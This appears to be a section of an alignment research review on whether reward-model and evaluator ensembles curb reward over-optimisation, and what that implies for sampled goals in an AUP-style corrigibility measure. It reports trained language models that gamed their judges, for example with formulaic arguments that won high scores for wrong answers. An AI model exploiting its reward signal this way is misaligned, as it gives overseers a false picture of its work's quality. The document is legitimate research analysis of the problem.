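### Ensembles since 2024

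Separate copies of a reward model may add little if they share a base model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ensembles of reward models over four rounds of training. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest language model's responses and trained another reward model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. Training one reward model on all the accumulated comparisons worked best. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved substantially and came close to that result. Some over-optimisation remained under every design. New comparisons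 probably helped because they covered the responses with which the language model had most recently learned to exploit the reward model, much as new goals test an agent that has adapted to the old ones.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement between two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and trained with different seeds, predicted low quality. It barely did for ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 for responses they had generated to make the two models disagree. A variance penalty may therefore add mostly noise until disagreement becomes large. They also acknowledge that a search based on disagreement can miss responses that fool every reward model.

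Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school-level maths problems using four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator. The model had learned to write formulaic arguments that led most of the evaluators to give high probabilities even to wrong answers.

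These evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on preferences, and one was the model being trained. The experiment still shows that separate pretraining can leave errors that an optimiser can find. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by giving a single evaluator the correct answers to only 1% of the training problems.

The broad finding from 2023, that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it, has held up. The stronger result of Coste and colleagues, that cautious rules practically eliminate it, hasn't carried over to these later settings. But the newer tests also use models that are small by 2026 standards, and they don't compare all the rules under equally strong training.

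The reported benefits may also be overstated if the final judge shares the ensemble's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checking, describes an experiment in which language models trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the separate gold judge. In another experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two, so an optimiser does not find every available error, at least not quickly.

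### How many independent judges are there?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much extra judges are worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. If every further judge were correlated to the same degree, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

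They also prove that nobody can measure the shared part of the error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose all four judges raise a response's score by one point. The response may be one point better, or all four may have made the same one-point mistake. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence of quality.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on 120 maths problems. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 answers and the judges selected one. The worst case and the variance penalty each selected 13 correct answers, the mean selected 12, and the best single judge selected 9. The differences between the rules are far too small to favour any of them.

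Selecting from 32 answers is weak optimisation. For answers drawn from a fixed source, the bound on how much error a search can exploit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 10 answers to 10,000 doubles it. Reinforcement learning changes the source, and Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee can fail when the language model and its training signal keep changing together. This fits the earlier linear model, in which combining shifts was far more effective than searching a longer list.

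### From reward models to sampled goals

The plateau at four or five reward models means that adding more from the same base caught few additional errors. Many errors could remain, so the plateau doesn't suggest that five sampled goals would be enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly the average of reward models from one distribution of training runs converges, but that average converges to whatever the runs have in common, including any shared mistake. Drawing more goals from one distribution likewise can't remove a mistake that those goals share.

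Correlated errors among reward models reduce the protection that an ensemble gives. Independence matters for sampled goals too, but AUP relies on correlation between goals. A designer should avoid a set of goals that share the same blind spot. Goals that all come from one image encoder or one language model run that risk, and changing only the random seed probably does little to reduce it. Goals from several encoders, language models and groups of people would be better, although different sources can still share a weakness, as the four evaluator families did.

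Leaving a goal out of the auxiliary rewards is like leaving a criterion out of a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained on rubrics. Stronger judges gave less undeserved credit. But when a rubric left out important failures, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case in which judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, even though the training judge was strong. Similarly, more accurate Q-functions wouldn't help an AUP agent detect harm to an unsampled goal.

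Worst-case aggregation has a different justification for goals than for reward models. The lowest score in an ensemble of reward models may be one model's mistake, so following it can mean rejecting useful responses, whereas a large loss on one sampled goal may be a real loss for anyone who holds that goal. The mixed results for reward models are therefore weak evidence against using the worst case in a corrigibility measure. They do confirm that using the worst case gives no protection when every member of the ensemble misses the same problem.

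*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a short list of rewards. This avoids depending on a few samples, but someone has to decide how strong the correlation must be. If a corrigibility measure used such a set, a principal's unusual goals could easily fall outside it.

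None of these experiments can establish how many sampled goals would be enough to be safe. The useful number of reward models depended on their training data, their base models and how hard the language model optimised against them. In a corrigibility measure, the goals would be correlated differently, and the errors would concern what people can achieve rather than how good a response is. The experiments also had a gold model or a known answer to check for mistakes against. Correct answers stabilised Rentschler and Roberts's training, but there is no ready equivalent for goals the principal doesn't hold, because nobody observes her pursuing them. Researchers could get a partial equivalent by assigning randomly chosen goals to volunteers and measuring how often they succeed with the AI on and with it off. They would have to keep those goals out of the AI's training, and the volunteers would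 have to try about as hard as people who really wanted the outcome.
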